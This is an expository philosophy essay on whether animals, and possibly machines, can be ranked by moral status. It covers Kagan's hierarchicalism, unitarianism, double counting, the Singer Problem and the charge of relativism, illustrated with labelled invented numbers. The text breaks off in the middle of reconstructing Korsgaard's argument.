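# Whether Non-Human Entities Can Be Ranked by Ethical Responsibility, and How Precise Such a Ranking Is

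## What is being ranked, and what the dispute is about

Moral status is how much an entity, or its interests, counts morally for its own sake. A stone has none, so breaking it may wrong its owner but not the stone. Most people grant a dog some moral status and an adult human more. Some philosophers have tried to develop this view into a theory that ranks animals, and perhaps one day machines, by how far they have properties such as sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure and pain) or autonomy (the capacity to set one's own goals by reasoning). Critics doubt that anyone can produce such a ranking without tacitly relying on their own preferences.

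If a fire is about to reach a frog and an adult human, and a rescuer can carry out only one of them, few people would toss a coin to decide. According to Eric Schwitzgebel in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, most philosophers give humans the highest place and think it worse to kill a human than a dog, a frog or a tree. It is easy to conclude that the rescuer should save the human, but harder to say whether that conclusion has anything to do with a ranking.

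### What a ranking would add

The rescuer has several reasons to pick the human that involve no ranking at all. The human stands to lose decades of projects and friendships, and the frog a few seasons of whatever a frog enjoys. The human may have children who depend on her. The rescuer may be her brother. Jaworska and Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, caution against inferring a higher status from a stronger reason to save. Their example is a rabbit. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on quite different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. If they are right, a rescuer has a much stronger reason to save the human than the rabbit, and would have it even if the two had exactly the same moral status. (McMahan does think that their status differs, but he needs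 other arguments for that.)

To isolate the effect of a ranking, suppose the frog and the human are in pain of the same intensity and duration, and there is only one dose of painkiller. There are no children or brother to consider, and each would benefit equally. Singer holds that "pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad", whoever feels them, so a coin toss would decide who gets the dose. His position is called unitarianism, which holds that everything that counts morally has the same moral status and that similar interests count equally. On the rival hierarchical view, moral status comes in degrees and similar interests can count differently, so the human gets the dose.

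A little arithmetic helps to keep the two cases apart. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of spending charitable money, proposed in a 2020 report that both camps could argue in terms of "status-adjusted welfare". Welfare is how well or badly things go for an individual. To adjust it, multiply the welfare at stake, w, by the moral status of whoever has it, s:

value = s × w

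Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the human would lose 1,000 units of welfare in the fire and the frog would lose 2. A unitarian sets s at 1 for both and gets a ratio of 500 to 1. Someone who gives the frog a status of 0.1 gets 5,000 to 1. Both save the human, so the fire is a poor test of whether humans outrank frogs in moral status. In the painkiller case, w is the same for the human and the frog, say 5, and the theories give different results. The unitarian's ratio is 1 to 1, and the other person's is 10 to 1.

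### Responsibility owed and responsibility borne

Ranking entities by "ethical responsibility" may mean ranking them by responsibility owed, which is what moral agents owe to an entity based on its moral status, or by responsibility borne, which is what an entity can itself answer for based on its capacities as an agent. For example, a frog may be owed something even though nobody blames it for eating flies.

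An entity can have a claim to good treatment without being answerable for anything. Human infants are in that position, and Rethink Priorities makes the same distinction when it says that counting morally does not entail moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for one's actions or to owe obligations to others. People understandably confuse the two senses, because some philosophers base the highest moral status on the same capacities that make someone answerable. Jaworska and Tannenbaum cite Immanuel Kant, who grounded dignity in autonomy, and Joel Feinberg, whose longer list of qualifying capacities includes the capacity to assume duties and responsibilities. On such accounts, whoever can bear responsibility is also owed the most. That is a substantive ethical claim that needs an argument, because it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

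The quarrel over rankings is mainly about responsibility owed.

### Counting at all, counting more, and having more to lose

Moral standing means counting morally at all, to whatever degree, so an entity either has it or doesn't. Rethink Priorities names two features that philosophers have proposed as its basis, sentience and agency. "Agency" here means only having desires, plans and preferences, and it is the more disputed of the two. If crude desires are enough, then spiders have moral standing, and it is hard to deny it to a computer program that plays video games well, which hardly anyone thinks has it.

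Moral status, by contrast, concerns how much an entity matters morally. Writers do not use "status" and "standing" consistently. Schwitzgebel's "superhuman moral standing", for example, would be superhuman moral status in the vocabulary used here. David DeGrazia defines a being as having moral status when moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. A sceptic might ask why we need the term if we can speak of obligations and interests instead. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021) reports two answers. DeGrazia's own is that the term is convenient shorthand. The other is that talk of status connects the moral facts about a being with its non-moral properties. A ranking needs that connection. The property in virtue of which an entity has moral status, such as sentience or autonomy,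 is called the status-conferring property.

Capacity for welfare is a separate concept, though Rethink Priorities remarks that many conversations supposedly about moral status are really about it. It is the range between the best and the worst that an individual's life can go. When measured at a single time, it is called "welfare range". In the arithmetic above, capacity for welfare limits how large w can get. It does not affect s, except on some theories that treat it as a status-conferring property.

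The word "can" in that definition can be read too narrowly or too broadly. Suppose a pig will spend her whole life in a gestation crate. If "can" means "given that she stays in the crate", her life can only go badly, and the definition fails to capture why the crate is a tragedy. If "can" covers anything imaginable, including a god giving her a superintelligent mind, her life can go fantastically well, but that doesn't help us decide how to treat a pig. The report uses the normal variation among typical members of the species, though "normal" and "typical" are hard to define. A large capacity also doesn't guarantee a large effect on a given day. A person at the doctor's knows why the procedure hurts and that it will soon end, while a dog at the vet's knows neither, so the dog may well suffer more despite having a simpler mind.

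A species is an abstract entity that feels nothing and has no moral standing, so saying that "frogs" rank below "humans" is shorthand for a claim about individuals. The claim might be about every frog, the average frog or a typical adult frog, and it can be true on one reading and false on another. This ambiguity matters little in comparisons with humans, but more for a group such as insects or fish, whose members differ enormously.

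### Three kinds of theory

Theories differ over how moral status depends on the property that confers it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes scalar, nonscalar and hybrid views.

On a scalar view, moral status rises with the property that grounds it. The standard example is Shelly Kagan's theory, which *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) roughly summarizes as "the greater one's relevant psychological capacities, the higher their moral status". On this theory, an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests.

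A nonscalar view gives equal status to everyone who qualifies. Tom Regan's test is whether an individual is the "subject-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, perceptions, memory and a sense of the future. Having more of these than the minimum does not raise an individual's status. For Regan, the frog in the fire has the same status as the rescuer if it qualifies.

On hybrid views, moral status comes in degrees below a threshold and is equal above it. DeGrazia has described a version in which the threshold is personhood. Status rises steadily up to that point, and all persons have the same status.

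Much of the three theories' appeal comes from how they treat humans. A scalar theory easily ranks a human above a frog, but if intelligence is the property, it also ranks a clever human above a less clever one. Jaworska and Tannenbaum note that this fits badly with the common conviction that both have an equally strong right not to be killed. Regan's theory makes all humans who qualify equal, but it extends that equality to a great many animals, which is more than most people will accept. The hybrid matches both popular views, that humans rank above frogs and that humans are equal to one another, but someone has to defend where it draws the line.

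A nonscalar theory need not be unitarian, since it can have several levels of moral status with equality within each. McMahan proposed three levels in 2002 and put human infants and the cognitively advanced apes in the middle one. A property can also come in degrees without moral status doing so. Even if sentience turned out to have a thousand measurable grades, a follower of Regan or Singer could still give all sentient creatures the same moral status. Measuring the property more finely yields a finer ranking only when combined with a theory on which the grades matter.

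### An order, and how much information it contains

Most people's ranking of moral status is incomplete. Clarke and Savulescu contrast it with the British peerage, in which every rank has a place: an earl outranks a viscount, and a viscount outranks a baron. People usually agree that humans stand above other animals, but no order among the other animals is widely accepted. A ranking like this, which settles some pairs (human and frog, human and crow) and leaves others open (crow and octopus), is called a partial order.

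Most people grant some moral status to apes, many to other mammals, some to birds and fish, and a few to insects. This orders animals by how many people think they count at all, not by how much they count. Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe that philosophers who accept degrees of moral status have not worked out in fine detail what each degree would involve. These philosophers have mostly written about the difference between creatures with some status and those with the most.

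Even a complete ranking of entities might give only their order, not how far apart they are. A scale that gives only order is called ordinal. Second place in a race, for example, doesn't show whether the runner finished a second or a minute behind the winner. "Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale, where zero stands for none of the thing measured. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram bag. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water.

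A numbered scale may give only an order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 to 10, but it is based on which minerals scratch which, so it shows only that a mineral rated 8 is harder than one rated 4, not how much harder. The later Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow hardness to be measured on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. An order can therefore be developed into a stronger scale if someone finds a procedure that supports it.

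An order is enough to decide between saving one frog and one human from the fire, but not between a thousand frogs and one human. Assuming that losses add up, the rescuer should save the frogs if losing one frog counts a five-hundredth as much as losing a human, but should save the human if it counts only a millionth as much. The human ranks above the frog in both cases. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider a large-scale version, in which the interests of insects taken together, or of AI systems in the near future, might outweigh those of humanity. Assessing that possibility requires knowing how much the interests of each count, not just how they rank.

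Donors face the same problem on a smaller scale. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which practical obstacles limit farmed insects to 1/300 of the animal movement's resources. Removing those obstacles is worth a great deal if the insects deserve a third of the resources, but almost nothing if they deserve 1/299.

### The charges and the reply

Critics make three complaints about graded moral status.

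The first is moral relativism, the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standpoint of a person or a culture. Humans made the ranking and chose properties in which humans excel, so "a human outranks a frog" would be true only from a human standpoint.

Another complaint is that people rank an entity low because they already want to eat it, own it or experiment on it. Clarke and Savulescu recall that defenders of slavery also justified unequal status by pointing to supposed natural differences between types of human.

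The last objection is false precision. The critic says that even if some order exists, nobody can show that a pig counts for a third of a human, or that a frog ranks above or below a trout.

Defenders reply to all three by pointing to measurable properties. Whether a frog feels pain and how far ahead it can plan are facts about the frog, and they do not depend on the opinions or interests of the person asking. If a ranking follows such facts, it can be wrong and evidence can correct it, unlike a preference. The slavery example partly supports the defenders, since the racial theories used to justify slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries lacked supporting evidence.

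Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* develops this reply into a plan. Researchers would start from the characteristics that matter morally. They would then look for proxies, observable traits that serve as evidence of a capacity nobody can observe directly, and weight each by its relative importance. Finally, they would search the scientific literature and score each species, estimating the uncertainty at every step. Jason Schukraft (2020) estimates that the work would take 5,000 to 7,000 person-hours and calls the measuring "tremendously difficult", so the defenders do not take precision for granted.

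Most of that work is ordinary measurement. A biologist can test whether a frog guards an injured leg, for example, and another biologist can repeat the test. The weighting is harder to classify, because no further experiment on the frog will show how much leg-guarding should count relative to, say, the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror.

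## Whether more of a property means more moral status

Weighing leg-guarding against mirror recognition makes sense only if having more of some property raises a creature's moral status. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan argues that it does. The essay is an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, to which several of the critics below respond.

### Kagan's argument

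Kagan reaches the hierarchical view from two premises:

1. The features that give a creature moral standing come in degrees, so some creatures have more of them than others.
2. Unless something special explains why not, whoever has more of those features counts for more.

If nobody can supply the special explanation, moral status comes in degrees too.

Ouyang explains that Kagan thinks either sentience or agency is enough for moral standing. A fly has minimal agency and may or may not feel anything, while a person has a rich cognitive and emotional life. Few people would deny that this is a large difference of degree.

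Someone might still resist the first premise by finding a relevant property that a creature either has or lacks. One candidate comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that persons have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act, like a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Arneson (1999) tests this proposal in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* by imagining two kinds of deer. They are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its desire to graze and wills that desire to stop. These deer have Frankfurt's property, but it is hard to believe that a moment's revulsion makes them persons. So although the property doesn't come in degrees, it doesn't seem important enough to settle a creature's moral status.

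The premise that more means more is easier to dispute. Kagan offers it only as a presumption, and it fails in some familiar cases. The right to vote depends on age, for example, yet a forty-year-old doesn't get twice as many votes as a twenty-year-old. But we can explain this case, because the age limit is meant to exclude children and a single cut-off is easy to apply. Kagan challenges the unitarian to give a similar explanation of why a person's much greater capacities make no difference to moral status.

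A unitarian can answer that sentience matters because it gives a creature interests. The size of those interests already determines how much is at stake, so there is no need to multiply them by a degree of moral status.

### Similar interests, different lives

Kagan coined the name "unitarianism" because "egalitarianism" already referred to views about the distribution of welfare. He grants that unitarianism has an advantage over his own view, because someone who has worked out what people owe one another can apply the same principles to animals unchanged, whether those principles concern the sum of pleasure and pain or a right not to be harmed.

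Arneson illustrates Singer's version with a toothache. If a rat's toothache is as intense as a child's, the two count equally, and if the rat's is slightly worse, policy should favour the rat. That offends common sense, which Singer regards as a poor guide. But a unitarian can still treat rats and children very differently. A child has an interest in learning arithmetic and a rat doesn't, so we don't wrong a rat by not teaching it.

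In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum give equal pains equal weight but give some beings stronger rights than others. They accept that a person usually has more to lose by dying than a simple animal does. Persons also have rights against being sacrificed merely because someone else would gain more. They base these rights on "narrative identity", a person's understanding of herself as someone who persists over time and has a life story. In their view, animals with less awareness of themselves over time have rights that are easier to override, and sentient animals with no self-awareness have no rights.

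On this account, two creatures' pains can have equal weight even if only one of the creatures is protected against being sacrificed. The account keeps the core of unitarianism because it gives an animal's pain full weight, but it still ranks individuals by the strength of their rights, which increases with self-awareness.

### Mice, cheese and malaria nets

*All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) sets out Kagan's main argument against unitarianism, which concerns how people should distribute resources. Its first premise is that even a mouse with a good life has much less welfare than most people. Many philosophers also accept some principle about how welfare should be distributed. Egalitarians want less inequality, prioritarians give extra weight to helping the worse off, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and desertists want individuals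 to get what they deserve. If mice have the same moral status as people, the gap in welfare between them is a serious moral concern on any of these principles. People would have to direct vast resources to mice, perhaps by "leaving expensive cheeses around for the mice to eat". Kagan finds that absurd, so he keeps the distributive principles and rejects equal status.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person has 100 units of welfare and a mouse has 5, and that a prioritarian values each life at the square root of its welfare, so that an extra unit is worth more to someone who has little. Raising the person from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05, while raising the mouse from 5 to 6 adds about 0.21, so the prioritarian would help the mouse first. If we then multiply each gain by moral status, with the person at 1 and the mouse at 0.1, the mouse's gain falls to about 0.02, and the prioritarian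 would help the person first.

Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that the result also depends on how much good the resources would do. They imagine spending $10 on either a malaria net for a person or an expensive cheese for a mouse. With the invented figures above, a net that raised the person's welfare by 20 units would add 0.95, while a cheese that raised the mouse's welfare by one unit would add 0.21. A unitarian who gives priority to the worse off would therefore buy the net. They admit this reply may not work against the sufficientarian version of the argument.

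The result also depends on prices. If $10 bought enough cheese to give five mice one unit each, the mice would come out ahead, 1.07 to 0.95. Here Brouwer and van der Deijl can appeal to practical limits. The cheese might disturb the mice's habitat, and making mice safer might harm other animals. Nobody can do much to lengthen a mouse's life, and a mouse cannot tell us which improvements it would prefer. Kagan concedes that there may not be much we can do for mice. These limits make unitarianism less demanding in practice, but they might not last. If someone invented a cheap way to make mice much happier, the unitarian would again have to choose between accepting a large duty to mice and keeping the distributive principle.

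Kagan complains that unitarianism demands too much, but Brouwer and van der Deijl point out that in his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, he defended a very demanding moral theory against that same objection. A hierarchist can reply that demandingness is only part of the complaint. Someone might accept that she should give away most of her income to poor strangers and still see nothing wrong with mice being worse off than people.

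That judgment is an intuition, and two critics doubt that we should trust it. Ouyang reports that Jeff Sebo thinks intuition should play a smaller role in moral reasoning. The worry is especially serious when humans judge other species, because people notice happiness and choice more easily in humans and would have to change their diets and much else if they decided that animals counted equally.

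Ouyang develops a similar objection by comparing humanity with an ancient Chinese emperor. If someone had told the emperor to give most of his wealth to ordinary people, he would have found the idea outlandish, and we now think that reaction showed only how power had distorted his moral judgment. Ouyang cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says there is convincing evidence that power over others reduces compassion and encourages people to treat subordinates as objects. Powerless humans can at least force the powerful to reconsider by petitioning, boycotting or revolting, but mice cannot. Ouyang therefore expects the bias to be stronger towards animals and harder to correct.

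Kagan has a partial answer to this. He agrees that people badly underestimate what animals can think and feel, and he condemns the way humans treat them, so his hierarchy is not simply a defence of human comfort. A belief can also be true even if people hold it because of a bias, and Ouyang does not claim that the argument establishes a duty to redistribute. Still, the argument from distribution relies on the intuition as evidence. If people would have the intuition whether or not it was true, it gives little support to graded status.

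### The same difference counted twice

Kagan also appeals to cases in which a person and an animal have equal welfare at stake. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, he is "inclined to judge that it would be better to aid the person". As in the painkiller case, only moral status could make a difference.

A unitarian counts a pain of 10 units as 10, whoever feels it. A hierarchist who multiplies welfare by status counts the same pain as 3 if the animal feeling it has a moral status of 0.3.

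Researchers cannot measure the size of an animal's pain directly, but they might estimate the animal's welfare range and use that to scale the pain. Suppose they estimate that the range is half a human's, and an injury causes a human 10 units of pain. If the same injury takes the animal equally far down its own scale, it causes the animal 5 units. The unitarian counts this pain as 5, while the hierarchist multiplies it by 0.3 for the animal's lower moral status and counts it as 1.5.

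| Case | Human's pain counts as | Animal's pain, for a unitarian | Animal's pain, for a hierarchist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pains of equal size | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Same injury, with half the welfare range | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

In the second case, the combined factor is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Whether that figure is reasonable depends on why each factor is below 1. If the welfare range is smaller because the animal's nervous system produces weaker sensations, and its status is lower because it cannot plan, the two reductions reflect separate facts. But if researchers halved the range because an animal that cannot plan doesn't dread tomorrow's injection, and then set its status at 0.3 because it cannot plan, they have wrongly penalised it twice for the same limitation.

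Brouwer and van der Deijl raise this objection against Kagan, because the capacities that determine moral status on his theory largely overlap with those that determine how much welfare a creature can have. They add that in some cases the capacities seem irrelevant. For example, if a villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately, the human's ability to appreciate fine art does not seem to matter. On a theory with rights, the same capacities may count yet again, by determining how much good would justify harming someone.

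The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects to what he calls "Kagan's double-counting hierarchy", but he doesn't reject degrees of moral status altogether. If "moral status" just means what moral agents owe to a creature, it can vary with the creature's capacity for welfare, because a creature with more to lose may be owed more. But he thinks we cannot use that capacity again to decide how much each of its interests counts. Degrees of status in this sense only summarise the differences in welfare.

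A hierarchist can defend the multiplication by saying that one fact may matter in two ways. The capacity for deep friendship gives a person more to lose, and it might also make the person more important. These claims are consistent, but the hierarchist needs a separate reason to accept the second, since the size of the loss is already in the calculation.

Some hierarchists sort interests into classes instead of multiplying. *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals* (Sencerz 2023) starts from Donald VanDeVeer's rule, which has three classes. Food and freedom from prolonged, intense pain are basic interests. An eagle's interest in flying is serious, because it can survive without flying but would be much worse off. A dog's interest in toys is peripheral. When two creatures have similar interests at stake, the rule permits us to favour the one with significantly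 greater psychological capacities. If the gap in capacities is large enough, we may even sacrifice an animal's basic interest for a human's serious one, but not for a peripheral one, such as killing a wildebeest to make a fly-swatter from its tail.

This avoids the false precision of 0.15. But the rule still permits us to give the only painkiller to the human rather than to a frog in equal pain, so it needs the same justification as the multiplier. Sencerz supports the relevance of mental capacities with the example of a driver who must run over either a human adult or a kitten, and says the driver should obviously spare the human. Sencerz would also spare a chimpanzee over a kitten, and a kitten over a snake. But a unitarian can agree with all of these judgments because the stakes are unequal, as they are in the fire example.

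### Whether any property raises status

In *Degrees of Moral Status*, the bioethicist David Wendler argues that no property increases moral status. He is responding to "two-factor" accounts, on which one property, such as sentience, gives an individual moral status and another, such as autonomy, increases it. Critics usually attack these accounts for what they imply about humans who lack the second property. Wendler thinks that this debate has reached an impasse, so he questions whether any property could increase moral status. He raises two difficulties, which he calls the problem of relevance and the need for a threshold. In *Life Without Degrees of Moral Status* (2023), he denies that moral status comes in degrees and discusses killing, pain and respect in separate chapters.

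Autonomy is plainly relevant to whether a surgeon should ask for someone's consent, since a creature that cannot set its own goals cannot give or refuse consent. It is much less clear why autonomy should make someone's toothache matter more. Also, if autonomy raises moral status, more autonomous adults will have higher status than less autonomous ones. To avoid this, the hierarchist needs a threshold above which more autonomy adds no status, and has to say where it lies and why.

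Kagan claims that the same features give a creature moral standing and affect how much it counts. His premises suggest the reply that if agency is relevant to whether a creature counts at all, it seems odd to say that having much more agency is irrelevant to how much it counts.

The reply works only if agency alone gives a creature moral standing, and Brouwer and van der Deijl deny that it does. Kagan's example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks we would wrong HAL by switching it off permanently, even if it felt nothing. He defines a desire as a disposition to act in ways one believes tend to bring something about. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that even a thermostat might have desires on this definition, because it registers the temperature and acts to change it. Kagan told them that genuine beliefs and desires require more complex representations and more complex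 interaction with changing circumstances. Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that anyone can find a morally significant line between levels of complexity. In their view, a creature cares about something in the morally relevant sense only if it experiences caring.

If they are right, sentience is the only feature that gives a creature standing, and Kagan has to explain why planning or reasoning raises its status. Basing higher status on greater sentience instead would repeat the double counting in the previous example if greater sentience means being able to feel more intense or varied pleasures and pains, because that ability already gives the creature a larger welfare range. So the hierarchist has good reason to defend agency as an independent source of moral status.

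Even then, moral status might affect how bad some wrongs are and not others. *Suffering and Moral Status* considers individuals that are "replaceable", meaning that it makes no difference whether one continues to exist or another takes its place. Such an individual might not matter in itself even though its pleasure and pain do. Someone who accepts this could hold that higher status makes killing worse but doesn't make pain any worse. That would be a kind of hierarchy, but it wouldn't support the 0.3 in the table.

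### Above and below ordinary humans

If more of a property means more moral status, there is no obvious reason for the scale to stop at human beings. Kagan accepts that "superior beings" could have a higher status than ours, a possibility he finds humbling but not unacceptable. Wendler sees the prospect of robots or enhanced humans with a higher status than ours as one reason to re-examine the belief that moral status comes in degrees.

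Suppose a robot had a moral status of 3. Its pain of 10 units would count as 30, so it would get the painkiller before a human in equal pain, for the same reason that the human got it before the frog. The robot would still not be entitled to enslave anyone, since beings with lower status also have moral claims. Brouwer and van der Deijl think Kagan deals convincingly with the worry about enslavement.

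Unitarianism doesn't guarantee that humans come first either. It rules out a status of 3, but not a welfare range three times as large as ours. If an injury took a robot with that range as far down its scale as 10 units of pain takes a human, the robot would suffer 30 units. The unitarian would then also give the robot the painkiller, because it was in more pain.

Humans with severe cognitive impairments are a harder case for Kagan. Some of them have fewer of the relevant capacities than many animals do, so a ranking based only on present capacities would put them below those animals. Kagan responds with "modal personhood", the fact that someone could have been a person, meaning a being with advanced psychological capacities. Ouyang gives the example of Tom, who has been cognitively impaired since a car accident ten years ago. Tom would have kept his capacities if he had avoided the accident,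 and Kagan thinks this raises his status now. A baby's potential to read novels can raise the baby's status in a similar way. Modal personhood and potential only raise the status of something that already has standing, so Tom and the baby must already have some sentience or agency.

Kagan concludes that severely impaired humans have higher status than animals with similar minds, but lower status than ordinary adults. He admits most people will find this hard to accept, at least at first, but he finds the alternatives less plausible. He also thinks workable moral rules might place many impaired humans higher than their capacities alone would suggest, because people are bad at recognising who falls just short of being a person and may be incapable of treating impaired humans as no more important than animals with similar minds.

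Modal personhood makes the ranking harder to describe as a measurement of the individual. Tom and an animal with similar capacities could get the same test results and still differ in status because of what might have happened to Tom, so we need to know which possibilities are close enough to count. A woman whose impairment is genetic is a less clear case, because she may never have had the potential to develop differently. Kagan imagines a "supervitamin" that turns a golden retriever into a person who writes poetry. In some sense, any retriever could have been a person if given that vitamin. Kagan needs to exclude possibilities that remote, but he can't determine where to draw the line by testing the dog. The same difficulty arose with the pig, whose capacity for welfare depended on what we meant by "can".

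Unitarianism doesn't match the common view of severe impairment either. On this view, Tom's pain counts as much as anyone else's, which is more than it counts on Kagan's theory. But an animal's equal pain counts just as much as Tom's, so being human gives him no priority. DeGrazia and Millum extend rights to some humans who are not persons, but for reasons other than the narrative identity that gives persons their rights.

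### Ordinary adults

The popular view that humans rank above other animals is hard to combine with another popular view, that humans are equal to one another. Arneson calls this difficulty the "Singer Problem". Combining them requires a principle that gives humans a higher status because of their superior cognitive capacities, but gives all human persons the same status even though their capacities differ too.

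He compares the difficulty to a society in which height determines moral status and everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, why doesn't someone who is six foot eight outrank someone who is barely over six feet? We could declare that extra height makes no difference above the line, but we would need a reason. The same goes for the capacity to reason or to choose one's own goals.

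One of Kagan's two answers is that the differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we can disregard them in practice. He finds this mostly satisfying. But suppose that two patients need the only available ventilator and are alike except that one has a status of 1 and the other a status of 0.99. That difference would be enough to break the tie. A doctor could ignore the difference, but she would then be acting as if the patients were equal while believing that they were not. Ouyang replies that most people think the patients really are equal.

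Kagan's other answer is that moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, so there are only a few broad levels of status, and all ordinary adults share one of them. This would be the special explanation that his second premise allows. A unitarian could reply that the rules best suited to beings like us might have a single level for every creature with moral standing. Kagan concedes that this is possible in principle but thinks it unlikely, since people can tell a person from a fish. Ouyang objects that Kagan has only postponed the problem. If future humans become better at detecting small differences in capacity and using them in their decisions, they will need more levels, and ordinary adults may end up on different ones.

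Singer's principle avoids assigning ordinary adults different moral statuses, but Arneson points out that it can still favor some of them over others because their interests differ. A creative genius may have richer and more complex interests than an average person, just as a human has richer interests than a baboon. If richer interests count for more, the genius's interests will often take priority. How much priority they get depends on what makes a life go well. If pleasure is the only good and pleasures differ only in amount, the genius gets no advantage from having more refined ones. But if the highest intellectual achievements greatly outweigh every lesser satisfaction, the average person's interests may count for very little, even though both people have the same moral status.

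## Whether a graded criterion is relativism

Kagan and Singer disagree about whether a child's toothache counts for more than a rat's equally bad one. Both assume that at least one of them is wrong, whereas a relativist thinks they could both be right.

Critics who call graded moral status "relativism" therefore need to show more than that status varies, because it can vary in several ways:

- On a graded view, such as Kagan's, an entity's status varies with how much of some property it has.
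- On a relational view, status varies with the entity's relations to others. A family's pet pig might outrank its sibling on a farm.
- On a relativist view, the truth of the claim itself varies with who is judging. "Dogs outrank pigs" might be true in one culture and false in another.

### Changing the judge

We can separate these claims by asking different people about the same entity. A biologist who studies frogs and a cook who serves their legs will probably give different answers about how much a particular frog matters morally. Relativism requires that both answers can be true. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since people also disagree about the age of the Earth. If moral status depends on how well a creature plans ahead, the two answers can't both be true, because the frog plans equally well whoever is judging it.

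A criterion can be relativist without having degrees. One example would give an entity full moral status if the judge's own society treats it as a person, and none otherwise. "Slaves have no moral standing" would then be true when a member of a slave-owning society said it, and false when said by someone whose society treated the same slaves as persons.

| Criterion | Is it graded? | Can the truth change when only the judge changes? |
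|---|---|---|
| The better a creature plans, the higher its status | Yes | No |
| Sentient creatures have full status, and nothing else has any | No | No |
| Whatever the judge's society treats as a person has full status, and nothing else has any | No | Yes |
| The fonder the judge's society is of a creature, the higher its status | Yes | Yes |

The test goes wrong if we confuse the judge with the person who has to act. A dog's owner has to feed it and a stranger doesn't, but that isn't relativism, because everyone can agree that the owner has to feed the dog. The test should keep the same owner and change only the person judging the case.

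### Three decisions

A critic could accept all of this and reply that the judge's standpoint comes in earlier, when someone chooses the criterion. Anyone who makes a ranking must decide which property matters, how to measure it, and how much each degree of it counts.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that crows score 8 out of 10 for planning and 4 for attachment to their companions, while dogs score 4 and 9. Suppose also that the scores are on a ratio scale and nobody disputes them. Someone who thinks planning confers status will rank crows above dogs, and someone who thinks attachment does will rank dogs above crows.

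Two people who both choose planning as the criterion can still disagree about how status depends on the score. If status rises in proportion to the score, a crow that scores 8 has twice the status of a dog that scores 4. If it rises with the square of the score, the crow has four times the dog's status. If every creature that scores above 3 has the same status, the two are equal. Testing the crows again would help only if the two people disagreed about the crow's score.

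The defenders' appeal to measurable properties partly answers the charge of relativism, because a ranking that uses the wrong score is wrong for everyone. Measurement can also remove someone's reason for a ranking. If a person puts fish at the bottom because she believes they feel no pain, evidence that they do should make her reconsider. But she can't learn from that evidence whether she was right to rank by pain.

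### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described the general difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He noticed that writers on morality start with claims about what is the case and then switch to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the switch.

The gap is easy to find in the reasoning that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, call the "properties approach". Put loosely, it goes like this:

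1. Anything with a certain property has a certain moral status.
2. This entity has the property.
3. So this entity has that moral status.

Researchers can test the second line, but the first is a moral claim, which no number of facts about frogs or crows will imply. A unitarian faces the same gap as a hierarchist. Even if a frog's pain is as intense as a person's, we can conclude that the two count equally only by assuming that equally intense pains count equally.

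The open question argument in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) counts against closing the gap by defining "moral status" as "capacity to plan". That definition would make the first line true automatically, and measuring a crow's planning would be measuring its status. Moore argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people do ask whether some pleasures are good, and they aren't confused about the language. In the same way, we can sensibly ask whether a creature that plans better counts for more, and Singer can answer no without misusing the words.

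Moore's argument only rules out defining moral status as a psychological capacity. Moral status might still turn out to be such a capacity, even though nobody could learn this by thinking about what the words mean. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, because the two terms don't mean the same thing, and yet water is H2O. Chemists could support this by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, but it is hard to say what experiment would show that moral status is the capacity to plan and not the capacity to feel.

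### What realists and constructivists say

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, there are right answers about which property matters and how much each degree of it counts, but we can't find them by testing animals. Realists can instead compare general principles with judgments about cases and give up whichever is less credible. Kagan and his critics do something like this when they argue about mice and cheese.

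A realist can point out that mathematicians don't rely on measurement either. No experiment shows that there are infinitely many prime numbers, yet it is true for everyone. So a question that measurement leaves open can still have the same answer for everyone.

However, nearly everyone who follows the mathematicians' proof about the primes accepts it, but Kagan and Singer might agree on every fact about the rat and still disagree about how much its toothache matters. The realist has to say that at least one of them is mistaken, and it isn't clear how he would find out which.

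Constructivists think moral truths come from what we commit ourselves to when we value things and act for reasons. This makes morality depend on beings who value things, but it need not vary between them if some commitments are unavoidable for anyone who acts for reasons.

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant, argues in her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that we are committed in this way to the moral standing of animals. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

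1. We can't rationally decide to pursue something unless we already take it to be good.
2. To do that, we have to assume that it is good for our natural inclinations, such as hunger, to be satisfied. We assume this about ourselves as sentient beings.
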